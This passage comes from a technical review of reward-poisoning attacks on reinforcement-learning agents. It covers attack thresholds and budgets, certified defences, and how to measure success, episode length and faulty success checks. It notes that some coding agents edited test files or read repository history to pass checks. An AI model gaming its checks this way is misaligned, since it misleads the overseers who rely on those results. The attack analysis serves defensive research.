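Plotting return lost against the size of each change gives a curve of a different shape. Xu and colleagues varied this size, B, on tasks with discrete actions and did not limit the number of altered steps. Their two selective attacks did little damage with small changes and more with larger ones, but the damage levelled off beyond a certain size. Their theory predicts this levelling off because, once a penalty is large enough to change which policy is best, increasing it has no further effect.

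### The cheapest attack on the grid

The thresholds for the small grid can be worked out by hand. The legal route earns 2 and the shortcut earns −2, so a bonus at the forbidden cell must exceed 4 to make the shortcut the better choice. Waiting earns −12, so attack B must lower the goal reward by more than 14 before waiting becomes the best choice. Attack C adds a penalty to each step. Each point of added penalty lowers the return of the legal route by 8 and that of the shortcut by 4, so the attacker must add more than 1 per step to make the shortcut better.

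The attacker's fourth option is to place a penalty on a cell that every legal route crosses and the shortcut avoids. A penalty of 5 lowers the legal route's return to −3, and the agent learns the same shortcut as under attacks A and C.

| Attack | Smallest change that works | Altered steps per episode, once learned | Total change per episode, once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bonus at forbidden cell | more than 4 | 1 | more than 4 |
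| B: lower goal reward | more than 14 | 0 | 0 |
| C: extra cost per step | more than 1 | 4 | more than 4 |
| Penalty on the legal route | more than 4 | 0 | 0 |

Attack A keeps adding its bonus for as long as training lasts. Over 10,000 episodes, a bonus of 5 adds up to a total change of nearly 50,000 if the agent soon settles on the shortcut. If the attacker penalises the legal route instead, and the agent takes that route 200 times before giving it up, the total is 1,000. Both attacks produce the same final policy and the same loss of 4. An evaluator who tested attack A under a cap of 10,000 on the total change might see the agent recover and so overestimate its robustness.

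Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule for an attacker who never touches the rewards of the target policy's own actions. For any other action a in state s, the smallest sufficient penalty is

$$\max\left(0,\; Q^{\dagger}(s,a) - V^{\dagger}(s) + \frac{m}{\mu(s)}\right).$$

Here V†(s) is the true return from following the target policy from s, and Q†(s, a) is the true return from taking a once and then following the target policy. The difference Q†(s, a) − V†(s) is the true advantage of departing from the target, which the penalty has to cancel. The last term is a safety margin m divided by how often the departing policy visits s, so rarely visited states need larger penalties. On the grid, if the target policy stays on the legal route after reaching it, the advantage is 4.

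An attacker who follows this rule alters the reward only when the learner departs from the target policy. If the number of departures grows in proportion to the square root of training time, they make up 1% of the first 10,000 steps but 0.1% of the first million. The average change to the reward per step therefore shrinks towards zero.

Rakhsha and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows neither the task nor the learning algorithm and faces a series of agents learning the same task. The attacker gives the early agents rewards decided by coin flips, which makes them explore widely, and uses what they reveal to attack the later ones. Their measure of attack cost adds a term for every step on which an agent departs from the target to the size of the changes, so it is not comparable with a plain sum of changes.

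### When a cap on each change stops the attacker

An attacker who can change each reward only slightly cannot achieve some targets, however long the attack lasts. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) worked out these limits for Q-learning in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Q-learning, like SARSA, keeps a table of action values, and their attacker knows the task and can read the table.

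Suppose no change may exceed B. The most an attacker can do to a value is to push every future reward the same way, which moves the value by

$$B + \gamma B + \gamma^2 B + \dots = \frac{B}{1-\gamma}.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that the agent's estimates eventually stay within this distance of the true values. To reverse a choice between two actions, the attacker can push one value down and the other up, closing a gap of at most 2B/(1 − γ). Three thresholds follow:

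- Below B₁ = (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state, the agent eventually learns the true best policy.
- Below B₂ = (1 − γ)/2 times the largest gap between the best action and the best one the attacker would accept, the attacker cannot enforce the whole target policy, although the agent may not settle on the true best policy either.
- Above B₃ = (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap the attacker has to reverse, the attacker can enforce the target policy on all but a finite number of steps.

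If an attacker wants to reverse a single choice with a gap of 1 in a task with a discount factor of 0.9, the attack must fail when B is below 0.05 and can succeed when B is above 0.95. The thresholds do not determine whether it can succeed between those values, and that range widens as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1, as on the small grid, B₁ and B₂ are zero and provide no guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a defence based on B₁, which is to design rewards so that the best action in each state is better than the others by a wide margin. This works against an attacker whose changes have a fixed maximum size. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise all three thresholds tenfold, but would not help against an attacker who can scale up the changes too.

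#### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The paper's other main result is about attack speed, measured by the number of steps on which the agent's table still disagrees with the target policy. A non-adaptive attacker fixes the reward change for each state, action and next state in advance, while an adaptive attacker also takes the agent's current estimates into account.

A fixed attack can be very slow because the attacker has to wait for the agent to explore. For example, an agent in a long corridor might have learned to walk left, so that it moves right only by accident, on one step in ten. The chance of five accidental moves in a row is one in 100,000. An attacker who needs to change what the agent does at the far right will be waiting for most of the training time for the agent to get there.

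The adaptive attacker ranks the states where it wants to change the agent's behaviour by distance from the start, and begins with the farthest because starting nearby could block the path to the states beyond. For each state, the attacker temporarily rewards the agent for heading there, teaches the agent the target action, and then moves on to the next state without undoing what the agent has learned.

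Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks need a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, whereas non-adaptive attacks need exponentially many. Their general theorem for non-adaptive attacks gives only an upper bound, so it does not show that these attacks must be slow. Stronger evidence comes from their example of a chain of states, in which ordinary random exploration takes exponentially long to try every action in every state.

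The faster attack also requires an attacker who can make larger changes and cares about only a few states. One term in the bound is (|A|/ε)^k, where |A| is the number of actions, ε the exploration rate and k the number of states the attacker wants to control. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, this term is 20 for one state and 3.2 million for five. An agent that withstands a fixed attack over a short training run may therefore have done so because the attack was slow, and a test with an adaptive attacker could give a different result.

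#### Rewards that must stay in range

Many tasks have rewards with a known range, so a learner could reject any reward outside it. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that this check can defeat an attacker who alters only rewards. The paper's example has two states and two-step episodes, and every observed reward must lie between 0 and 1. In each state the agent can stay or switch.

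| State | Reward for staying | Reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent to always stay, but can change only the rewards for switching. From state 1, staying twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The attacker can cut the reward for switching only as far as 0, so an agent that switches and then stays in state 2 still earns at least 0 + 0.6 = 0.6. Whatever the attacker does, this is at least 0.1 more than the target policy earns.

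The attack is impossible only because the attacker may not change the rewards for staying. Raising the reward for staying in state 1 to 0.35 would make the target policy worth 0.7, but the attacker would then have to change the rewards by a total of 0.2 in every episode that starts there. Rangi and colleagues impose the restriction because altering the target policy's own rewards makes the total change grow in proportion to the number of episodes, T.

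When rewards have no fixed range, the attacker can make switching as unattractive as necessary. Rangi and colleagues prove that the total change to the rewards then needs to grow only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the number of episodes. This holds against any learning algorithm whose losses grow at the best possible rate, and the attacker does not need to know the task beforehand. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total change over a million episodes would be about 1,000, compared with a million under linear growth.

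A range check takes little computation and would probably catch very large changes. However, the theorem shows only that the check makes some tasks and target policies safe. On the small grid, a penalty of 5 on the legal route would pass the check, because it gives a reward of −6 and the range already includes −9 at the forbidden cell.

### A test for whether a task can be attacked cheaply

Rangi and colleagues found one task that resists attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for whether a task resists attack, which applies to a class of tasks called linear Markov decision processes. In these tasks, a list of d numbers φ(s, a), called features, describes each action a in each state s. The reward at step h of an episode is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a)·θ_h, and the probabilities of the next state are also linear in the features.

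The test looks for altered weights θ†_h that would make the target policy π† the best one. It solves a convex program, a kind of optimisation problem for which standard software reliably finds the best solution, and maximises a gap g subject to three constraints:

$$\begin{aligned}
&Q^{\dagger}_h(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ge g + Q^{\dagger}_h(s,a) \quad \text{for every other action } a,\\
&\phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\cdot\theta^{\dagger}_h = \phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\cdot\theta_h,\\
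&\lVert\theta^{\dagger}_h\rVert \le \sqrt{d}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint makes the target action better than every alternative by at least g, counting later rewards as well as the immediate one. The second leaves the target action's own reward unchanged, so the attacker changes no rewards once the agent follows the target policy. Both apply only in states that the target policy visits. The third limits the size of the altered weights in the same way that the size of the original weights is limited.

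If the largest possible g is positive, an attacker can force the target policy on any learner whose average loss per episode shrinks to zero, and the average amount of poisoning per episode becomes negligible. If it is zero or negative, no such general attack exists. In the two-state example of Rangi and colleagues, the target policy lost by 0.1, so g is −0.1.

Linearity can protect a task by preventing the attacker from changing each action's reward independently. Suppose an episode lasts one step, and the target action's features are the average of those of two other actions. Whatever weights the attacker chooses, the target action's reward is the average of the other two rewards, so it can never exceed both. If each action in each state has a separate feature, as in a table, the attacker can lower one reward without affecting the rest, and only the third constraint limits the attacker.

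Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a task intrinsically robust if its gap is zero or negative. For a negative gap, their proof shows only that one standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, resists every attack with a small budget. This rules out an attack that works on all learners, but a different learner might still be vulnerable in the same task.

For an attacker who first has to estimate the task, the same paper bounds the budget needed for a two-stage attack at roughly T^{3/4}, given further assumptions about the learner and the data. Over a million episodes, this comes to about 32,000, again ignoring constants. If this attacker's test fails, the task may still be vulnerable to another attack.

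#### Trying the test on simulated robots

Few realistic tasks are linear, so to try the test on three common simulations, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a method that learns features in which a task looks approximately linear. They then solved the program for each set of features and ran the attack for up to 20,000 episodes. The attack aimed to make HalfCheetah run backwards, the car in MountainCar climb the wrong hill, and the pendulum stay at 90 degrees instead of upright.

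The paper describes collecting 200 environments, 100 for each verdict (vulnerable or robust), but a 98% success rate on one of the three tasks suggests that the real number was 100 per task. It judges each attack by whether the attacker's running total flattened out and whether the agent's policy approached the target.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: attack succeeded (cost / policy) | Predicted robust: attack failed (cost / policy) |
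|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% / 100% | 94% / 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% / 98% | 92% / 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% / 97% | 95% / 93% |

The predictions were much better than chance, but they erred in the more dangerous direction. Between 5% and 12% of the environments predicted to be robust were not, depending on the task and the criterion.

The policy criterion is also doubtful. It compares the weights of two neural networks, and networks with very different weights can choose the same actions. An attack could make the agent adopt the target behaviour and still be counted as a failure, so the agreement for robust environments may be too high.

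A larger obstacle to using the test in deep learning is that the learned features vary from one training run to the next, so the same simulation can come out vulnerable in one run and robust in another. A result therefore applies only to a particular set of features and target policy, and does not establish that HalfCheetah itself is robust. The paper's conclusion describes accurate predictions in the original environments, but the safer reading is the warning in its theoretical section that there may be no guarantee for the original, often non-linear, task.

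### Certificates for offline learning

Attack experiments show how much return an agent can lose. A certificate is a proof that the agent will keep at least a certain amount of return under every attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) produces such certificates for agents that learn from a stored log. It uses a technique from differential privacy, which protects individuals in a dataset by adding random noise during training. The noise limits how much a few records can affect the result, and therefore what an attacker can achieve by changing them.

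One certificate covers the average return. If returns lie between 0 and b, and an attacker changes at most r records, the poisoned policy π̃ satisfies

$$V(\tilde\pi) \ge e^{-\eta}\left(V(\pi) - b\,\zeta\right),$$

where π is the policy learned from clean data, and η and ζ are privacy parameters that depend on r and on the noise. With ζ close to zero, an η of 0.69 guarantees about half the clean return.

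The other certificate covers individual actions. Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different random noise and have them vote on the action in each state. Overturning a vote with a larger winning margin takes more altered records. A state's radius is the largest number of altered records that provably cannot overturn its vote. The stability ratio is the share of steps in an episode whose radius is at least a chosen threshold. If four steps have radii of 3, 10, 0 and 12, the stability ratio at a threshold of 5 is 50%.

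A budget of r can mean r whole episodes, if the attacker interferes while the log is being recorded, or r single steps, if the attacker edits the log afterwards. The logs for two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, each held 2 million steps, with 976 episodes for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout. The results below are for agents trained with deep Q-learning. COPA, an earlier certificate, covers only whole episodes.

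| Game and training | Clean return | Mean radius, single steps | Mean radius, whole episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway, noise 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway, noise 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | – | 10.1 |
| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout, noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout, noise 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
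| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | – | 6.6 |

At a similar clean return, the new certificate's mean radius is almost six times COPA's in Freeway but only slightly larger in Breakout. The defence also lowers clean return, by 20% in Freeway and 30% in Breakout at the highest noise level. With C51, another learning algorithm, the Breakout return fell from 389.3 to 102.7. Return under attack should therefore be compared with the agent's return without the defence, because a guarantee of half a weakened agent's return can be a small fraction of that.

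In their main result, Liu and colleagues guarantee that average return falls by less than half when up to 7.17% of episodes are poisoned in Freeway, or up to 2.05% in Breakout. They give COPA's corresponding limits as 0.008% and 0.0075%. Those percentages would be less than one episode in logs of this size, so they probably come from different logs or a different way of counting. The apparent 900-fold improvement over COPA in Freeway is therefore unreliable.

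The 7.17% amounts to 70 episodes. Altering a single reward counts as altering the whole episode, so the guarantee covers at most 70 altered rewards if each is in a different episode. In Freeway, the mean radius of 160 single steps is only 0.008% of the log. Attacks on online learners often alter around 1% of steps, which would be 20,000 steps in a log of this size. The comparison is loose because the tasks and learning methods differ, but it shows that certificates cover much smaller budgets than experiments test.

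The certificates have other limits. A radius guarantees that the agent will take the same action as before, but not that the action is good. A stability ratio of 90% does not guarantee 90% of the return, because one changed action can lead the agent into states that the evaluator never checked. Even when the bound on average return holds, some episodes can have very low returns. None of these guarantees applies to an agent that learns online, where its changing behaviour determines what data it sees next.

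### A guarantee that depends on the attacker's thrift

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee performance under the true rewards without limiting the attack budget. They assume instead that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that leaves the target policy best by a set margin. Under this assumption, the agent can infer from the poisoned rewards which true rewards might have produced them.

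In a problem with a single state and two actions, the agent observes rewards of 1.0 for action a and 0.9 for action b, and knows that the attacker uses a margin of 0.1. The observed rewards differ by exactly this margin, so the attacker may have raised a and lowered b by the same unknown amount x, where x is zero or more. The true rewards are then 1.0 − x and 0.9 + x. An ordinary agent chooses a and loses heavily if x is large. An agent that picks each action half the time earns an average of 0.95 whatever x is.

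The general defence follows the same logic. Let V̂(π) be a policy's average return under the poisoned rewards. Banihashem and colleagues show that its true return is

$$V(\pi) = \hat V(\pi) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\Gamma_i(\pi), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0,$$

with one term for each alternative action that the target beats by exactly the margin. The agent does not know the α_i, which describe how hard the attacker pushed. It can calculate Γ_i(π), which compares the states and actions that π visits with those favoured by the alternative. The defended agent chooses the policy with the highest poisoned return among those for which every Γ_i is zero or more. Its true return is then at least as high as its observed return. For this agent, and under this assumption about the attacker, the observed return is a trustworthy lower limit.

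They measure damage as "attack influence", the true return of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy. This differs from the loss defined at the start of the section, because an agent that learns badly has a high attack influence even when nobody attacks it. In their example, a chain of four states, the best policy scores 0.34, the attacker's target policy −0.42 and the defended policy 0.03, so the defence reduces the attack influence from 0.76 to 0.31. (The caption to their figure attaches −0.42 to the poisoned rewards, but the improvement they describe makes sense only if −0.42 is the target policy's score under the true rewards.)

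The defense does not always help. In some environments, the defended policy can earn a lower return in the worst case than the attacker's target policy would have.

The guarantee also fails if the attacker does not make the smallest change that achieves its goal, because the agent assumes that it does. Suppose the true rewards in the two-action example are 0.5 for a and 1.4 for b. The smallest attack raises a by 0.5 and lowers b by 0.5, which produces the observed rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. Another attacker leaves b unchanged and raises a by 1, to 1.5. The margin is still 0.1, so the agent again picks each action half the time. It observes an average reward of 1.45 but earns a true average of 0.95. Banihashem and colleagues measure the size of an attack by the square root of the sum of squared changes, which makes the second attack about 40% larger. Many of the other studies use the total absolute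 change, which is exactly 1 for both attacks.

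## Task success and episode length

Agents that behave differently can earn the same true return. In the 20-by-20 grids of Majadas and colleagues, where the goals differ in value and later arrivals earn less, three different agents would each have a discounted return of about 0.19: one that always reaches the goal worth 0.5 in 20 steps, one that reaches the goal worth 1 in 33 steps, and one that reaches the goal worth 1 in 20 steps but fails in half its episodes.

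If an attack produced all three agents, episode length would show that the second is slow, and the success rate would show that the third is unreliable. The first would look undamaged on both measures unless the evaluator also recorded which goal it reached.

### Measuring success and length

In a test of N episodes, let s_i be 1 if the agent completes the task in episode i and 0 if it does not, and let L_i be the number of steps the episode lasts. Then

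$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{mean length} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L_i, \qquad \text{time to success} = \frac{\sum_i s_i L_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

Success rate measures how reliably an agent completes the task, but not how quickly. Failures and timeouts have to stay in the denominator, as they do in *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, because otherwise an agent that often gets stuck would look more reliable than it is. Time to success measures speed, but only over successful episodes, and is undefined if there are none. Mean episode length covers every episode, so it mixes quick successes with crashes and timeouts.

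Xu and colleagues' action-evasion attack would affect only episode length in an open room, but it could reduce the success rate to zero in a maze with many junctions.

Estimating a success rate precisely takes hundreds of episodes. If an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, runs from about 50% to 69%. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, a benchmark for real robot arms, calculates that narrowing the range to five percentage points either side takes about 380 trials, and that detecting a five-point difference between two policies takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials. Running this many episodes is practical in simulation. However, Wilson intervals leave out variation between repeated runs, as *Mind2Act World* (2026) notes of its own. Testing one poisoned agent for more episodes does not show how another training run under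 the same attack would turn out.

Some episodes may be invalid because the simulator malfunctioned. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) bounds the success rate by counting all suspect episodes as failures, then all as successes. For one robot policy, the bounds were 75.8% and 98.5%. With a range that wide, a drop of ten percentage points under attack would be weak evidence that the attack had worked.

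A low success rate should be compared with that of a random policy. Majadas and colleagues excluded agents with exploration rates above 0.6 from one comparison because those agents reached goals by chance. If a random policy succeeds in 15% of episodes, a poisoned agent that also succeeds in 15% may have learned nothing useful.

### What a long or short episode means

A mean episode length of 150 steps is poor in CartPole, where the agent should keep the pole up for 500. In MountainCar, where shorter episodes are better, it is halfway between the worst result, 200 steps, and the roughly 100 steps that Xu and colleagues report for the best policy. An episode that runs to the time limit is therefore a success in CartPole but a failure in MountainCar.

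| Task | Time limit | An episode that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | The pole stayed up, which is the best result |
| MountainCar | 200 | The car never got out, which is the worst result |
| Hopper | 1,000 | The robot did not fall, but may not have moved |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | No information, since every episode reaches the limit |

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes a further condition that can end episodes early in Hopper but not in HalfCheetah. An agent can also stay upright without doing the task. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) found in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that some unattacked agents in simulated movement tasks learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive. An attacker who adds a reward at every step could encourage the same behaviour. In offline learning, the recorded data can also favour long or short episodes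 regardless of the rewards.

An episode may end early because the agent succeeded, because it crashed or because a rule stopped it. *Gymnasium* (2024), a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, separates termination, when the agent reaches a state that ends the episode, from truncation, when time runs out. This helps, but reaching the goal and driving into a wall both count as termination. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), which studies attacks other than reward poisoning, separately records collisions, leaving the road, straying from the route, standing still and running out of time. Its evaluators can therefore distinguish an attack that stops the car from one that steers it off the road.

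Automatic stops can make failed episodes as short as successful ones. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent moves through a building to answer questions, and an episode ends after eight consecutive steps without progress. On the small grid from earlier sections, that rule would stop the waiting agent of attack B after eight steps, which is also the length of the legal route, so episode length would no longer reveal the attack.

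Stops can affect learning too. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could halt a robot with an emergency stop. When one stage of training treated these stops as ordinary episode endings, the robot needed fewer of them but its success rate collapsed, even though the reward in that stage was always zero. An evaluator who looked only at the number of emergency stops would have seen an improvement.

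### When the agent solves only the easy episodes

Suppose a clean agent completes all 100 episodes of a test, taking 4 steps on each of the 60 easy ones and 14 on each of the 40 hard ones. Its mean time to success is (60 × 4 + 40 × 14)/100 = 8 steps. After an attack, the agent still solves the easy episodes in 4 steps but fails all the hard ones. With a limit of 20 steps, the results are as follows.

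| Measure | Clean agent | Poisoned agent, hard episodes time out | Poisoned agent, hard episodes crash at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Time to success | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean length | 8 | 10.4 | 3.2 |

The average time to success has halved, although the poisoned agent is no faster in any episode, because it fails the slow episodes and the average excludes them. To avoid this, the evaluator can give both agents the same starting states and compare their times only on the episodes that both complete. In this example, both agents then average 4 steps, and the damage appears in the success rate.

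Mean length rises to 10.4 if the agent times out, but this depends on the step limit, and with a limit of 100 steps it would be 42.4. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of robots finding their way around obstacles, records each failure as the full timeout of 3,600 seconds and attributes one method's poor average time to this large value.

Navigation researchers often combine success and efficiency in one measure, success weighted by path length (SPL). *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) defines it as

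$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)},$$

where ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path and p_i the length of the path the agent took. If 4 and 14 steps are the shortest possible, the poisoned agent scores 0.6. An agent that completed every episode by paths two-thirds longer than necessary would score the same.

The score also depends on path length, so *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against comparing scores across task sets with very different path lengths. A two-step detour lowers an episode's score to 0.67 on a four-step path but only to 0.88 on a 14-step path.

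### How time limits hide slow successes

With a limit of 10 steps instead of 20, the clean agent would also run out of time in the hard episodes. Both agents would then have a success rate of 60% and a time to success of 4 steps. If the poisoned agent also times out, both would have a mean length of 6.4 steps, and none of these three metrics would reveal the attack.

An episode cut off at step 10 shows only that the agent did not succeed within 10 steps. Statisticians call such data right-censored. Arkhangelskiy recommends reporting the whole curve F(t), the share of attempts that have succeeded by time t. In the example with a 20-step limit, both agents' curves rise to 60% at step 4, but only the clean agent's curve reaches 100%, at step 14. The median time to success over all episodes is 4 steps for both agents, so it does not show this difference.

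An agent that has crashed will never finish, so Arkhangelskiy gives it an infinite time to success but treats a timeout as censored. When episodes are cut off at different times, the Kaplan–Meier method estimates the curve using only the attempts still under way at each moment. It assumes that the attempts cut short would have gone on like the others, which is doubtful if the evaluator stops agents because they look stuck.

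The curve also gives a more reliable average, the restricted mean time:

$$\text{RMST}(\tau) = \int_0^{\tau} \big(1 - F(t)\big)\,dt.$$

The average time to success can include failures by counting every attempt that has not succeeded by time τ as τ. With τ at 20 steps, the average is 8 steps for the clean agent and 10.4 for the poisoned one, whether the poisoned agent's failed attempts time out or crash at step 2.

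No single time limit suits every comparison. In Arkhangelskiy's trials, the robot policy GR00T completed 51% of operations within 30 seconds, ahead of OpenPI at 47% and ACT at 44%. But ACT was the most likely of the three to finish before a human operator, because it had more very quick successes.

Continuing the test past the deadline for success is a simple way to lose less information. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a ship simulator, counts an arrival at an anchorage as a success only if it comes within a grace period of at most ten steps after the time a recorded ship took. The simulation continues for up to 300 steps beyond the recorded time, so the results still include late arrivals and collisions.

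Whether to extend a test depends on whether the time limit is part of the task or only makes training convenient, a distinction made by Pardo and colleagues. When their Hopper agent knew how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended to gain distance. This helps if the task ends at the limit, but in a longer run the agent would fall. Another agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps but learned to treat the cutoff as an interruption, and it could hop for at least a million steps. If the limit is only a convenience, a longer test can reveal damage that doesn't show within the training limit.

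Evaluators should report the limit, the share of episodes that reached it, and the success rate at several earlier cutoffs.

### The reward-machine study

Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, used success rate and time to success to test agents that rely on a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through a task. The automaton changes state when it receives event labels, such as one for pressing a button. The attacks corrupt these labels after training, without changing the training rewards or the agent's policy. The results are therefore useful for judging the two measures but are not evidence of robustness to reward poisoning.

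The three tasks share a map of three rooms and a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. In Cookie World, it presses a button and then finds a cookie in one of two rooms. In Keys World, it fetches two keys, one at a time, to open two doors on the way to a goal. In Symbol World, it reads an instruction and collects the matching symbol, and it receives a reward of −1 if it collects a wrong one. One move in ten has a random outcome. Nodari tested each agent for 1,000 episodes of at most 500 steps.

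In one attack, Nodari removed labels at random. In another, the attacker always removed the label for a chosen empty room. The results below are for agents trained without reward shaping, a method that adds intermediate rewards to guide learning.

| Task and attack | Share of label outputs tampered with | Success rate | Time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World, no attack | 0% | 100% | 35.8 |
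| Cookie World, random removal | 50% | 88% | 43.3 |
| Cookie World, targeted removal | 89% | 20% | about 36 |
| Keys World, no attack | 0% | 100% | 65.0 |
| Keys World, random removal | 50% | 41% | 110.2 |
| Keys World, targeted removal | 100% | 0% | – |
| Symbol World, no attack | 0% | 100% | 18.6 |
| Symbol World, random removal | 50% | 100% | 22.3 |
| Symbol World, targeted removal | 99% | 30% | about 19 |

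Under targeted removal, the Cookie World agents failed in four out of five episodes, but when they succeeded, they were as quick as before. Nodari found no significant change in time to success under this attack in any task. By contrast, under random removal, the Symbol World agents succeeded in every episode but took about 20% longer.

For Symbol World, Nodari also recorded how failures ended, which a success rate does not show. Under targeted removal, failed episodes lasted the full 500 steps and earned 0, so the agents were stuck. When Nodari instead inserted false labels at random into half the outputs, failed episodes lasted about 23 steps and earned −1 because the agents went straight to the wrong symbol.

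The share of tampered labels is harder to interpret because it depends on episode length. In the Keys World attack that altered the smallest share of labels, the attacker removed a label only when it would have moved the reward machine into a chosen next state. The success rate fell to 34%, with as few as 0.13% of outputs altered. Removing one label in each failed episode and none in the others would give that figure, since one label in 500 is 0.2% and 66% of episodes failed. One removal in a successful 65-step episode would be 1.5%. The share reached 100% for targeted removal because the agent stayed in the hallway for the whole episode and kept producing the label that the attacker was removing.

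The Keys World results come from only one agent. Most of the ten trained without reward shaping had learned to walk into walls at certain spots and had relied on random exploration to get free. When Nodari tested them without exploration or an attack, their success rate was about 30%, so Nodari discarded all but the one that had learned properly. Without that baseline test, Nodari could easily have blamed the attack for these failures.

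### When the success check is wrong

In a grid world, the program can detect exactly when the agent has eaten the cookie, but in more realistic tasks the success check can be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the success checks for 142 tasks in three simulated robot benchmarks. A language model compared each instruction with the code of its check and built situations where the two should disagree. A second model then judged images of the scene without seeing the code.

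Of the 61 defects found, 40 let the robot pass without doing the task, for instance by lifting a bottle it was supposed to shake. The other 21 caused robots to fail even though they had followed the instruction. For example, one robot failed because it picked up two bottles as asked but did not hold them at the centre of the table.

After repairing the checks, Song and colleagues rescored the same episodes. The verdict changed in up to 9.1% of a policy's episodes. For the policy with the most changes, the old check had been too strict, and the success rate rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. The policies kept their ranking on all three benchmarks, but success rates on individual tasks changed far more. On a bell-clicking task, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20% because its gripper usually stopped above the bell. Another policy kept all its successes under the same repair.

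Errors in the success check cancel out in a comparison between a clean and a poisoned agent only if they are equally frequent for both. Poisoning makes this less likely because it can lead the agent into situations the designers never tried. For example, an agent that learned from poisoned rewards to stop just above the bell would still have a high success rate under the original check.

Coding agents can exploit success checks without any attacker. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that, before its developers added defences, agents edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% and read the repository's history, which could contain the answer, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. Faults in the environment can also distort rewards. If the software fails to build, the agent may receive 0 whatever it writes, so LEGO-RL's developers record a setup failure instead.

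The measured success rate also depends on when success is checked. *OpenRUA* (2026) and *SOLE-R1* (2026), two studies of robot control, count an episode as successful if the success condition holds at any step, even if the robot later undoes its work. A poisoned agent that picks up a cup and then drops it could pass such a test. Song and colleagues' repaired checks require the condition to hold for one second.

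In navigation, comparing the oracle success rate with the ordinary success rate can reveal a similar problem. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines the oracle success rate as the share of episodes in which the agent comes close enough to the goal at any point. If the oracle rate is much higher, the agent can find the goal but often fails to stop there.

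Some success checks are too coarse to detect how the agent reached the result. *Faster and Better?* (2026) describes a task in which a robot has to take a drink from a fridge, and the attempt counts as a success even if the robot drops the juice carton on the way out. Such harm falls under rule compliance.

### When partial completion should count

Partial completion should earn partial credit when each part of the task is useful on its own. A robot vacuum that cleans nine of ten patches has a success rate of zero, but the flat is nearly clean and its true return is already 9 out of 10. An agent in Keys World that opens one door and stops has achieved nothing its user wanted, so partial credit there is useful mainly for finding the stage at which the attack took effect.

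Small losses at each stage can add up to a large loss of success. If a task has five stages and the agent completes each stage 90% of the times it reaches that stage, it completes the whole task 59% of the time. An attack that lowers the rate at each stage to 80% would cut the overall success rate to 33%.

Partial scores can also reward an agent that never finishes. *Mind2Act World* therefore reports a progress score from 0 to 100 beside the success rate, and an episode scores 100 only if it succeeds. *RoboChallenge* (2025), a benchmark with real robots, awards up to ten points per run for completed stages and deducts half a point for each retry, so a run can succeed with a low score. Evaluations should record retries separately because, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, a 90% success rate with retries is not equivalent to 90% at the first attempt. An agent that succeeds in only 68% of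 attempts will reach about 90% if it always gets a second, independent try.

A partial score should also cover any finished work the agent might undo. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, uses two scores for moving workpieces. The first is the share of workpieces the robot has transferred, and the second also includes the pieces that were already in place. If a robot delivers all four of its pieces but knocks three of the six existing ones out of position, it scores 100% on the first and 70% on the second.

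## Rule compliance

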